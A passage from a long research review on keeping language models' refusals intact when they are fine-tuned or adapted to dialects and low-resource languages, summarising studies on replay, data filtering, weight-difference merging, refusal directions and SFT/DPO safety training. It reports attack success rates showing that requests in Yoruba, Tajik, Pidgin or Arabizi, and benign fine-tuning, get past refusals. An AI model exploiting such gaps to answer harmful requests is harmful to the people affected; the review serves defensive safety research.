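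All of this work was in English, and Alssum and colleagues had added the safety behaviour themselves. Granite's makers used a longer process, and training a model to write Yoruba probably changes it more than training it on 5,000 maths problems. Replay is a promising remedy for adapted chat models, but it still needs to be tested on one.

### Removing the most damaging examples

Another option is to leave out the harmless examples that weaken refusals most. The DataShield team rank the examples before training begins. They take 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and record the model's activations as it reads both. The average difference gives a "compliance direction". They then score every fine-tuning example by how far its answer would move the model in that direction:

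score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

h is the average activation over an answer, y′ is the answer in the dataset, y is the answer the model would have given itself, and v is the compliance direction. To save time, they estimate h(y) from the end of the prompt instead of generating an answer.

They tested the method by dropping the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples from Dolly or from Alpaca, a similar set of everyday instructions. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests:

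| Chat model | Data | Before fine-tuning (%) | All examples (%) | Worst 20% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
| | Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| | Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |
| | Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 51.25 |

(The 78.50% for Qwen may be a copying error, because the results for that model on all three benchmarks also appear in the same table for Llama-3-8B under a rival method.)

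Filtering always helped, but models trained on Dolly still complied with about half of the harmful requests or more. The damage evidently comes from more than a few bad examples. Training on 1,000 random Dolly examples raised Llama-3-8B's compliance rate from 12.75% to 37%. Training on 1,000 of the highest-scoring examples raised it to 91%, while 1,000 of the lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 2%.

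This remedy would be awkward for a dialect project building a chatbot, because the filter removes the highest-scoring examples first, and these tend to be the long answers to open questions that the team wants in the new language. One is a reflection on the joys and miseries of parenthood. Another high-scoring Dolly example is less innocent, since it explains how to fake a fever with a light bulb. Low-scoring examples are mostly short answers, such as that cats don't have wings. The DataShield team didn't measure how useful their filtered models were.

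### Adding the safety back

DIPLomA, a three-step method from Sarasua and colleagues, requires the base and chat versions of the same model but does not train the chat version.

1. Continue pre-training the base model on text in the new language.
2. Subtract the base model's original weights from the chat model's. The difference, ΔW, is everything that instruction and safety training changed.
3. Add that difference to the weights of the language-adapted model.

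As a formula:

W_new = W_adapted + α · (W_chat − W_base)

The number α sets how much of the difference to add. In a model with only two weights, the base version might have weights (1.0, 2.0) and the chat version (1.3, 1.9), so ΔW is (0.3, −0.1). If continued pre-training on Basque moves the base version to (0.8, 2.5), the new model's weights with α = 1 are (0.8 + 0.3, 2.5 − 0.1), or (1.1, 2.4). With α = 0.6, they are (0.98, 2.44).

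The new model combines the changes from Basque text and chat training, although it never went through the two in sequence. That keeps the Basque training from overwriting refusals, but the changes can still conflict. In the example, chat training raised the first weight and Basque training lowered it. Adding the two changes gives an in-between value that neither round of training produced, so testing is needed to find out whether the refusals still work.

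Sarasua and colleagues tested the method with α = 1. The share of safe answers in Basque was 55%, up from 7% for the original chat model, and in English it stayed at 94%. Some of the Basque gain may come from better grammar, since a coherent refusal is easier to recognise, but the method clearly restored some refusals. The base model fine-tuned on translated instructions also wrote good Basque, but only 5% of its answers were safe.

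The result varied with the model and the language. GPT-4o, which was slightly more generous than the human judges in Basque, gave these figures for safe answers:

| Model | Language | Original chat model (%) | DIPLomA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Basque | 1 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Basque | 4 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Basque | 20 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Basque | 14 | 62 |
| | Welsh | 21 | 86 |
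| | Swahili | 26 | 79 |

The pre-training mixture also affected safety. It normally included 20% English text, a form of replay that uses ordinary documents instead of safety examples. Without the English text, the 8-billion-parameter model was slightly safer in Basque (72%) but less safe in English (72%, down from 94%), and it could barely follow English instructions.

#### How much of the difference to add

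Huang and colleagues had introduced the idea two years earlier as the "chat vector". They added the vector to the Chinese model that they had adapted from the base version and fine-tuned. Its unsafe answers fell from 66% to 7.5% on insults and from 37.5% to 2.5% on crime. Both rates were lower than those of the model adapted directly from the chat version.

But a model with the full vector sometimes answers in the wrong language. Another team's Chinese model, without fine-tuning, answered only 21% of the safety prompts in Chinese and the rest mostly in English. With the vector at half strength, it answered nearly all of them in Chinese, but the rate of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The half-strength vector worked well only on a version fine-tuned in Chinese, which always answered in Chinese and gave unsafe answers about insults only 1.5% of the time.

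Sarasua and colleagues found that the model wrote better Basque at α = 0.6 than at 1, with 88% of its answers judged correct instead of 79%, so someone tuning α for fluency might choose the lower setting. They didn't report safety at that setting, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it could be much worse.

### Which remedy suits which project?

| Remedy | Extra work | What the developer needs | Main drawback |
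|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (DER) | Stored examples added to training | A safe starting model and perhaps a few hundred safety examples | More over-refusal |
| Adding back the weight difference | One subtraction and one addition per weight | Base and chat versions of the same model | Partial recovery, and sometimes answers in the wrong language |
| Filtering (DataShield) | Half an hour on one GPU per 10,000 examples | Access to activations, and 100 harmful requests with both kinds of answer | Much of the damage remains |

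NileChat is a good candidate for adding the weight difference, because Alibaba publishes both a base and a chat version of Qwen-2.5-3B, and El Mekki and colleagues already merge weights to combine their two dialect models. This would take about three billion subtractions and as many additions, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Since NileChat has already been fine-tuned in both dialects, Huang and colleagues' results are a reason to try half strength as well as full strength. Expectations should be modest for a model of this size, given the 44% for Llama-3.2-3B in Basque.

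For Kakugo, replay looks like the better fit, because Granite can already refuse and the pipeline fine-tunes it anyway. Devine and colleagues could give Granite a set of harmful English prompts before adaptation, keep the refusals and their logits, and mix them into each language's training data. Alssum and colleagues used 5%, which would be 2,000 examples in a set of 40,000, and the same 2,000 would serve for all 54 languages. Filtering would also be quick, at around two hours per language on hardware like the DataShield team's, but it would remove the long, open answers that make up most of Kakugo's data.

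## Do refusals learned in one language hold in a dialect or low-resource language?

Suppose a model has learned in English to refuse requests for a forged passport, and someone asks it for one in Moroccan Arabic. For the refusal to carry over, the model has to represent the Moroccan request internally as harmful, much as it does the English one, and that representation has to trigger a refusal. If the first step fails, the model doesn't detect the harm, and if only the second fails, it detects the harm but answers anyway.

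There is some evidence that refusals can carry over between languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the refusal direction, the direction in a chat model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses, in 14 languages. A direction computed from English prompts also worked in the other languages. But nearly all of these were languages with plenty of text, such as German and Japanese. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language, fitted the pattern worst.

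### How far refusals fall

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages to the same set of prompts and tested the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B. It complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Tajik result is a warning for anyone who expects a large relative to protect a small language. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet. (Ivanova didn't test Persian, so the alphabet may or may not be to blame.)

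In these figures, any answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, so the Tajik figure may include nonsense answers. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but only 16% of the attacks succeeded.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a similar decline across three chat models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Arabic, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages. The drop varied a lot between models. In the low-resource group, Gemma-2-9B still refused 70.3% of harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused only 28.8%.

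*LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a much smaller benchmark of West African languages, shows a similar drop. Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each language. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. It's hard to say how much of this drop comes from the language, because the English requests were blunt while the others had local cultural framing. The classifier also searched for English refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. With 14 prompts per language, one answer changes a refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

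Faruna measures the loss as 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English), which gives 0.61 for Igala. The 0.55 in the paper is the English refusal rate minus the Igala rate.

Refusals can weaken in a well-resourced language too. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) tested small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models in English and Italian, and most were less safe in Italian. Fine-tuning on English safety examples sometimes failed to improve their safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Italian text is plentiful online, so poor comprehension is a less likely explanation here than for Tajik or Igala.

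### Is the refusal signal missing or just weaker?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' internals instead of counting refusals. Its dataset, LoDNA, covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and draws mainly on Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question to get a literal version, then rewrote it as people in their community might put it, keeping the harmful intent. The change can be tiny. In one Swahili pair about opening a fake bank account, *bandia* becomes *feki*, a word borrowed from English.

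The team recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, in a layer around the middle of the network. For English, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, r_en, is the English refusal direction. They did the same in each African language to get r_new, then measured how much of the English signal remained:

retained component = (r_en · r_new) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

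In a model with only two activations, r_en might be (2, 0) and r_new (0.2, 3). The retained component is then 0.4 ÷ 4, or 10%. The model treats harmful and harmless prompts in the new language differently, but nearly all of the difference lies in a direction unrelated to refusing in English. A negative value means that harmful prompts lie further from the English refusal side than harmless ones do.

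The table gives the retained component in percent, for literal and then localised prompts.

| Chat model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 / 2.4 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 / 4.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | −7.4 / −7.6 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0.5 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

The figure is below 10% for eleven of the twelve model-language pairs. The exception is Llama in Swahili, where native speakers who read the models' answers also found it comparatively good at refusing. Localising the prompts lowered the figure in ten of the twelve pairs, by at most about three points.

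I would expect these percentages to be too pessimistic, were it not for one awkward detail.

The harmless English prompts came from a different dataset than the harmless African-language ones, and the Twi set came from a collection of translated text. Some of r_new may therefore reflect a difference in topic or format rather than harm. But the choice of dataset can't explain why Llama retained 27.3% in Swahili and −1.6% in Hausa, because those two languages share a source of harmless prompts.

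Aziz and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their tests included the same Llama and Qwen models, and their languages included Swahili and Amharic. They computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of outscoring a harmless one. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the models refuse.

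Suppose, for example, that a model refuses prompts that score above 10. Harmful English prompts average 14 and harmless ones 2, while in Swahili the averages are 8 and −3. The model separates harmful from harmless prompts well in both languages, but it refuses few of the harmful Swahili ones. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* gives a similar account of Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, in which the refusal mechanism exists but fails to activate.

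The two findings are compatible, because a weak signal can still rank prompts correctly. The signal's strength seems to vary by language. When Ivanova artificially strengthened the English refusal signal, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian but stayed above 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped much more in those two languages. Either step can therefore fail, and we can't tell which one did from the refusal rate alone.

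### Arabic dialects

Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic have an advantage over Twi because they share much of their vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic, which models handle fairly well. Abdelnasser and colleagues gave three Arabic-centred models the same harmful prompts in the standard language and in dialect. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over eleven kinds of harm, with controversial answers counted as unsafe.

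| Model | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

Rates differ far more between models than between dialects. Only ALLaM's improvement in Egyptian and Karnak's two increases are statistically reliable. Across all prompts, the rate for Qwen 3.8 27B, a multilingual model, was 1.4% in standard Arabic, 2.5% in Egyptian and 3.6% in Moroccan. The increase was sharper for requests that infringe intellectual property, from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%, depending on the dialect.

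These small shifts may not hold for NileChat. Annotators checked 1,440 answers from the three Arabic-centred models and found that over 98% were in standard Arabic, whatever the dialect of the prompt. El Mekki and colleagues trained NileChat to answer in dialect, which takes it further from the standard Arabic in which most Arabic models learn to refuse. The dialect prompts were also machine-translated, and native speakers checked only a sample of the Egyptian ones.

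*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts sampled from a set that native speakers wrote in standard Arabic and five dialects. The models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of the prompts. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic judge tended to miss unsafe answers, and the paper doesn't report rates by dialect. In a separate test, the best classifier of safe and unsafe prompts did worst on Moroccan Arabic, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.85, against at least 0.95 for every other variety.

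Models fail much more often on harder prompts, even in standard Arabic. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) had people rate seven models' answers to 801 prompts, many designed to get around refusals. Most of the models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts. A low failure rate on plain requests is therefore little assurance that a model will refuse a determined user's unsafe requests.

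#### Arabic in Latin letters

Many people type Arabic in Latin letters, a style known as Arabizi. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five chat models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in several forms of Arabic. Refusals generally changed less in Egyptian and Levantine than in Arabizi, for which these are the results:

| Chat model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
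|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 8.3 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 43.8 | 3.3 |
| ALLaM-7B | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.8 | 49.6 |

ALLaM and Llama refused almost half of the harmless prompts (last column), so much of their apparent safety may come from a general tendency to refuse prompts in Arabizi.

The Qwen2.5-3B row is most relevant to NileChat, which started from the base version of that model. Zbib and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals in standard Arabic. Afterwards it refused 92.8% of harmful prompts in a large, mostly standard Arabic test set, but only 34.8% of those in Arabizi. The Arabizi figures are rough because GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts, and annotators judged only 22 of 30 sampled prompts natural or mostly natural. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that refusals learned in one script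 can fail in another.

### Three different failures

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without helping with it. Zbib and colleagues had people review 44 answers that didn't effectively refuse harmful prompts, across all the forms of Arabic. The reviewers judged 25 harmful, 9 a mixture of refusal and harmful content, 6 confused or irrelevant, and 4 safe.

**The model doesn't understand.** In one of Oppong and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-7B answered a Twi prompt in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof. In another, AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages without safety training, directly answered an English question about self-injury but responded to the Twi version with an invented Bible verse. The Twi response was harmless because the model handles Twi poorly, not because it was being cautious.

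*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages. Native speakers scored each answer separately for comprehension and harm. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, showed understanding of only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Most models understood Yoruba poorly, which lowered the success rate of attacks without making the models safe. *AfriGuard* (2026) makes the same distinction in its scoring, giving low safety scores to answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent.

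**The model understands and complies.** In Anyanwu and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate against GPT-4o Mini was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. In Pidgin, the share of harmful answers reached 50% for one model. Compliance can be hard to tell from incoherence. Asked in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral-7B responded that it would find one, then began a numbered list whose first item was just "goods". Oppong and colleagues call this a coherent, compliant answer in their main text, but they say in a note beside the example that the model had only a limited understanding of the prompt.

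**The model misses a local harm.** A model can understand every word of a request without knowing that a nickname is an ethnic insult or that a particular election rumour could set off violence. LoDNA's localised prompts mostly don't test this, because they express harms from an English list in local terms. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 prompts specifically for Nigeria, on subjects such as political misinformation and ethnic stereotypes. The models did worst on stereotypes and discrimination, where 44% of attacks in Pidgin succeeded.

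*Jais 2* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of about 3,100 questions that 22 native Arabic speakers wrote about risks particular to the Arab world. The Jais team's reading of sampled answers suggests that earlier work with this benchmark overstated how unsafe models are in Arabic, because the automatic judge flagged too many harmless answers.

### Can better fluency make a model less safe?

If adaptation teaches a model to understand a language or dialect but not to refuse harmful requests in it, some of the model's incoherent answers will probably become harmful. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured both comprehension and harm in the same model before and after adaptation.

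The reasoning can be put as a simple product:

harmful answers = share of requests understood × share of those that the model answers harmfully

Suppose a model understands 30% of harmful requests in a dialect and gives harmful answers to half of those. Its attack success rate is 15%. If adaptation raises understanding to 90% and changes nothing else, the rate triples to 45%. To keep the rate at 15%, the model would have to give harmful answers to only one in six of the requests it understands.

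Understanding a language could also help a model refuse harmful requests in it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent of Anyanwu and colleagues' six models across the three languages, so competence in a language and stable safety can coexist. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why DeepSeek-R1's 70B student refused more often in Chinese than its starting model did. But in Li and Lee's experiment, the versions of Llama-2 that wrote more Chinese were generally more toxic.

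Whether understanding a language better leads a model to refuse more harmful requests or answer more of them probably depends on whether the starting model can already refuse. For Kakugo's students, understanding Yoruba better might connect Yoruba requests to refusals that Granite learned in English, provided that fine-tuning doesn't weaken those refusals. NileChat started from a base model, so it had far fewer learned refusals to build on. It also understands Moroccan Arabic far better than Alibaba's chat version of the same model does, so it very likely understands more harmful Moroccan requests, but how many of them it answers is unknown.

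## What safety training works in a low-resource language?

The most direct way to make a dialect model refuse harmful requests is to train it on such requests in the dialect, each paired with a good answer. Several teams have tried this in languages with little written text. In their results, the training method matters, but the content of the examples and how well the model already handles the language seem to matter more.

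### Writing the examples

Most teams translate an English collection of harmful prompts, but large safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful text. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid these refusals by using templates. A model finds the few words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with a labelled gap. "How do I make a pipe bomb at home?" would become "How do I make [weapon] at home?", which is harmless enough to translate. The pipeline then fills the gap in the new language. From 2,500 English prompts, it produced well over a million prompts in 44 languages.

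A correctly translated prompt can still have little relevance to speakers of the new language. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) machine-translated prompts from two English sources into Indonesian and checked a sample. A quarter of the sampled prompts from one source weren't fluent, and 28% of those from the other had little relevance to Indonesia. A native speaker then edited the prompts, replacing social security numbers with Indonesian identity numbers and the name DeShawn with Slamet. The team also wrote 321 prompts about Indonesian subjects and generated more like them with QwQ-32B, a less restrictive model than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had blocked too many of the requests. They checked the generated prompts by hand.

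Native speakers may also have to restore harmful meaning that machine translation has weakened. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found that Google Translate softened harmful language when translating into Hausa. If a harmful answer becomes mild in translation, a model learns little from it as an example of what to avoid. For 3,000 of the 10,000 examples, their editors corrected the grammar, restored the original meaning, adjusted the level of formality and replaced Western organisations with local ones. They left the rest unedited.

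None of these teams trained the same model on equal amounts of translated and native data, so the value of this editing is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same prompt templates with either generic or local terms and tried them on two models. Both versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but of the harmful behaviours that succeeded in either version, fewer than half succeeded in both. Localised prompts therefore seem to reveal additional failures without being harder to refuse overall.

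The training data also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to limit over-refusal. Templates make these easy to produce. For example, "How do I make [weapon] at home?" becomes harmless when "orange-blossom water" replaces the weapon. Neuwinger and colleagues added short, harmless requests because almost all the short requests in their safety data were paired with refusals, which could have taught a model to refuse requests for being short.

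Automatically written look-alikes aren't always harmless. When native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals that the team counted as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable.

### Refusals alone, or pairs of answers?

A set of prompts and refusals is enough for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs a worse answer to each prompt. Its loss for one pair is:

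L = −log σ( β · [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before DPO began.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the model moves away from the frozen copy. A common value is 0.1.

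Each square bracket measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Suppose a user asks in Moroccan Arabic how to forge a passport. The better answer is a refusal, and the worse one gives instructions. The table shows invented log-probabilities for the two answers before training and after each of two possible training runs, with β = 0.1.

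| | Refusal | Instructions | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −40 | −30 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −35 | −45 | 0.13 |
| Outcome B | −50 | −70 | 0.05 |

The loss starts at −log σ(0), or 0.69, because nothing has changed yet. In outcome A, the refusal gains 5 and the instructions lose 15. The number inside σ is then 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−15) = 2, so the loss is 0.13.

Outcome B has an even lower DPO loss because the instructions lost more probability than the refusal, which became about 22,000 times less likely. The probability that both answers lost goes to other text, which might be a better refusal or gibberish. SFT would penalise outcome B, because its loss depends only on the refusal's probability. Neuwinger and colleagues combined the two by adding a small SFT term for the better answer to their DPO loss.

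### Singlish: real forum posts

The study closest to a dialect project is *Safe at the Margins*, in which Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) worked on Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. They built prompts around posts from a local forum and Singaporean sections of Reddit instead of translating prompts. One type of prompt was a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans.

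They trained SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been adapted to Southeast Asian languages without explicit safety training. For the toxic posts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as the better answers and SEA-Lion's toxic replies as the worse ones. For the harmless posts, they kept SEA-Lion's normal replies as good examples.

A harmless post therefore had a good answer but no bad one, so DPO couldn't use it. The team also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference method that needs only single answers labelled good or bad and could therefore use both kinds of post. They trained on 25,000 samples, half of them harmless, and tested on another 25,000. All figures are percentages:

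| Training | Toxic posts that got a toxic reply | Toxic posts refused | Harmless posts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on toxic posts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement. The model trained with DPO alone refused more than two-thirds of harmless posts, but the last row suggests that this was largely due to the data, because KTO had the same problem when trained without the harmless posts. In both cases every preferred answer was a refusal, so the model learned to refuse.

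Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. The 99% figure is close to their best model's refusal rate (99.6%). At least 8% of that model's replies to toxic posts counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because the toxicity classifier reacted to refusals that mentioned the insult.

The harmless posts were also fairly easy. One is about waiting for military service, and another asks how to find an annual salary on a government website. A 1% refusal rate on posts like these is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse harmless posts that look more like toxic ones. The test covered only toxicity and included no requests for practical help with crime.

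### Using DPO to reduce over-refusal

Neuwinger and colleagues first fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on refusals, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and general instructions. They then built DPO pairs from each model's own answers. Each model answered the safety prompts several times, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers. If a model had both refused a harmful prompt and complied with it, the two answers formed a pair, with the refusal preferred. For harmless prompts, a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal.

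After SFT, the models rarely complied with harmful prompts, so few of those prompts produced a preference pair for DPO. For Apertus, an open model from a Swiss project, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts. DPO therefore mainly trained the model not to refuse harmless prompts.

The next table gives results, in percent, before training, after SFT and after DPO. The first two are averages over 60 languages on prompts made from HarmBench.

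| Starting model | ASR | Harmless look-alikes refused | Maths score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, base | 14.2 → 3.3 → 1.5 | 1.6 → 13.5 → 7.7 | 49.9 → 45.2 → 46.9 |
| Apertus-8B, chat | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chat | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

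SFT sharply cut the attack success rate (ASR) in every model but increased over-refusal. A second judge classified most over-refusals after SFT as partial or hedged rather than outright. DPO then reduced over-refusal in all four models, although Olmo still refused almost a fifth of the harmless look-alike prompts.

In the Apertus rows, the base model and the chat model ended with almost the same ASR. This is encouraging for a project like NileChat, because a team can apparently add refusals to a base model without first finding a safe chat version. The base model's starting figures are less reliable because some of its averages include languages with very few scored answers.

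Results improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training set as in those included. Kakugo, which covers 54 languages, might therefore not need safety examples in every one.

### Hausa: safer, or just incoherent?

Lemofouet and colleagues adapted their examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset with a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on either the 3,000 corrected examples or all 10,000, with or without DPO afterwards. They tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts and used Gemini to judge the answers.

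All five models, including the untrained one, scored a perfect 100% for refusing harmful prompts. The score is meaningless, because the judge counted any harmless answer as safe. Asked how to steal candles from the American chain Bath & Body Works, the untrained model produced muddled sentences about the shop and didn't refuse. (Localisation evidently missed that prompt.)

The other scores are more informative. For helpfulness and quality, a good answer earns one point and a middling answer earns half a point, and the table gives the average as a percentage.

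| Training | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (%) | Language quality on harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

SFT taught the model to refuse in recognisable Hausa. With 10,000 training examples, 45% of its answers to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality. It also began refusing many more harmless questions (one SFT model refused to name the emir of Kano), probably because all its training prompts came from categories of harm.

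The 7,000 uncorrected translations improved SFT on every measure in the table, so a team that can't edit every translation still has reason to use the unedited ones. But the experiment doesn't show whether editing is worthwhile, since it didn't compare equal numbers of edited and unedited examples.

DPO appeared to remove both the over-refusal and the fluency, and 94% to 95% of answers to harmful prompts were rated low in quality. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the drop in fluency to the DPO loss, which rewards the gap between two answers rather than good Hausa. Outcome B in the passport example shows how that could happen.

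Another possible explanation is that the DPO stage accidentally lost the earlier fine-tuning. After DPO, the models scored almost the same as the untrained model on every measure in the table, and some of their answers were nearly identical to its answers. When asked about *dahu*, a millet dish, the untrained model and both DPO models answered in Chinese. Without a check for lost fine-tuning, this experiment is weak evidence that DPO damages fluency.

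Even the helpfulness scores may be too high. One SFT model wrongly described *dahu* as an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated the answer helpful and its language high-quality.

### Indonesian: can a standard language protect its neighbours?

Azmi and colleagues tested ten models on 500 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian and on versions of the same prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. They tested each model only in languages it supported. In formal Indonesian, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 4.4% for Gemma 2 9B to 40.2% for Sailor2-8B, a model built for Southeast Asia. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of the formal prompts and 34.8% of the Sundanese ones.

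They then fine-tuned three of the regional models for one pass on 2,014 harmful prompts with safe answers from GPT-4o, all in formal Indonesian. These are the numbers of unsafe answers, out of 500, before and after:

| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 | 201 → 35 | 164 → 29 | 196 → 45 | 178 → 45 |
| SEA-LION | 55 → 17 | 70 → 21 | 125 → 55 | 129 → 71 |
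| SeaLLMs | 36 → 29 | 46 → 14 | 70 → 35 | – |

Every change except SeaLLMs' in formal Indonesian was statistically significant. The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, although neither was in the safety data. The size of the improvement varied by subject. Sailor2's unsafe answers to malicious requests in formal Indonesian fell from 39 to 1, but SEA-LION's unsafe answers about misinformation in Sundanese only fell from 23 to 21.

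The test probably overstates somewhat how well the training works, because the training and test prompts came from the same pool and GPT-4o both wrote the safe answers and judged the results. Azmi and colleagues also didn't check whether the models had begun refusing harmless requests. That is a serious omission because training only on harmful prompts raised false refusals in the Hausa results.

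Safety training in Modern Standard Arabic may help protect dialects too, but Zbib and colleagues' model, trained to refuse in standard Arabic, still refused only about a third of harmful prompts written in Latin letters. A safer plan is to use many standard Arabic examples and add some in each dialect and script that users will type.

### Why did earlier training help so little?

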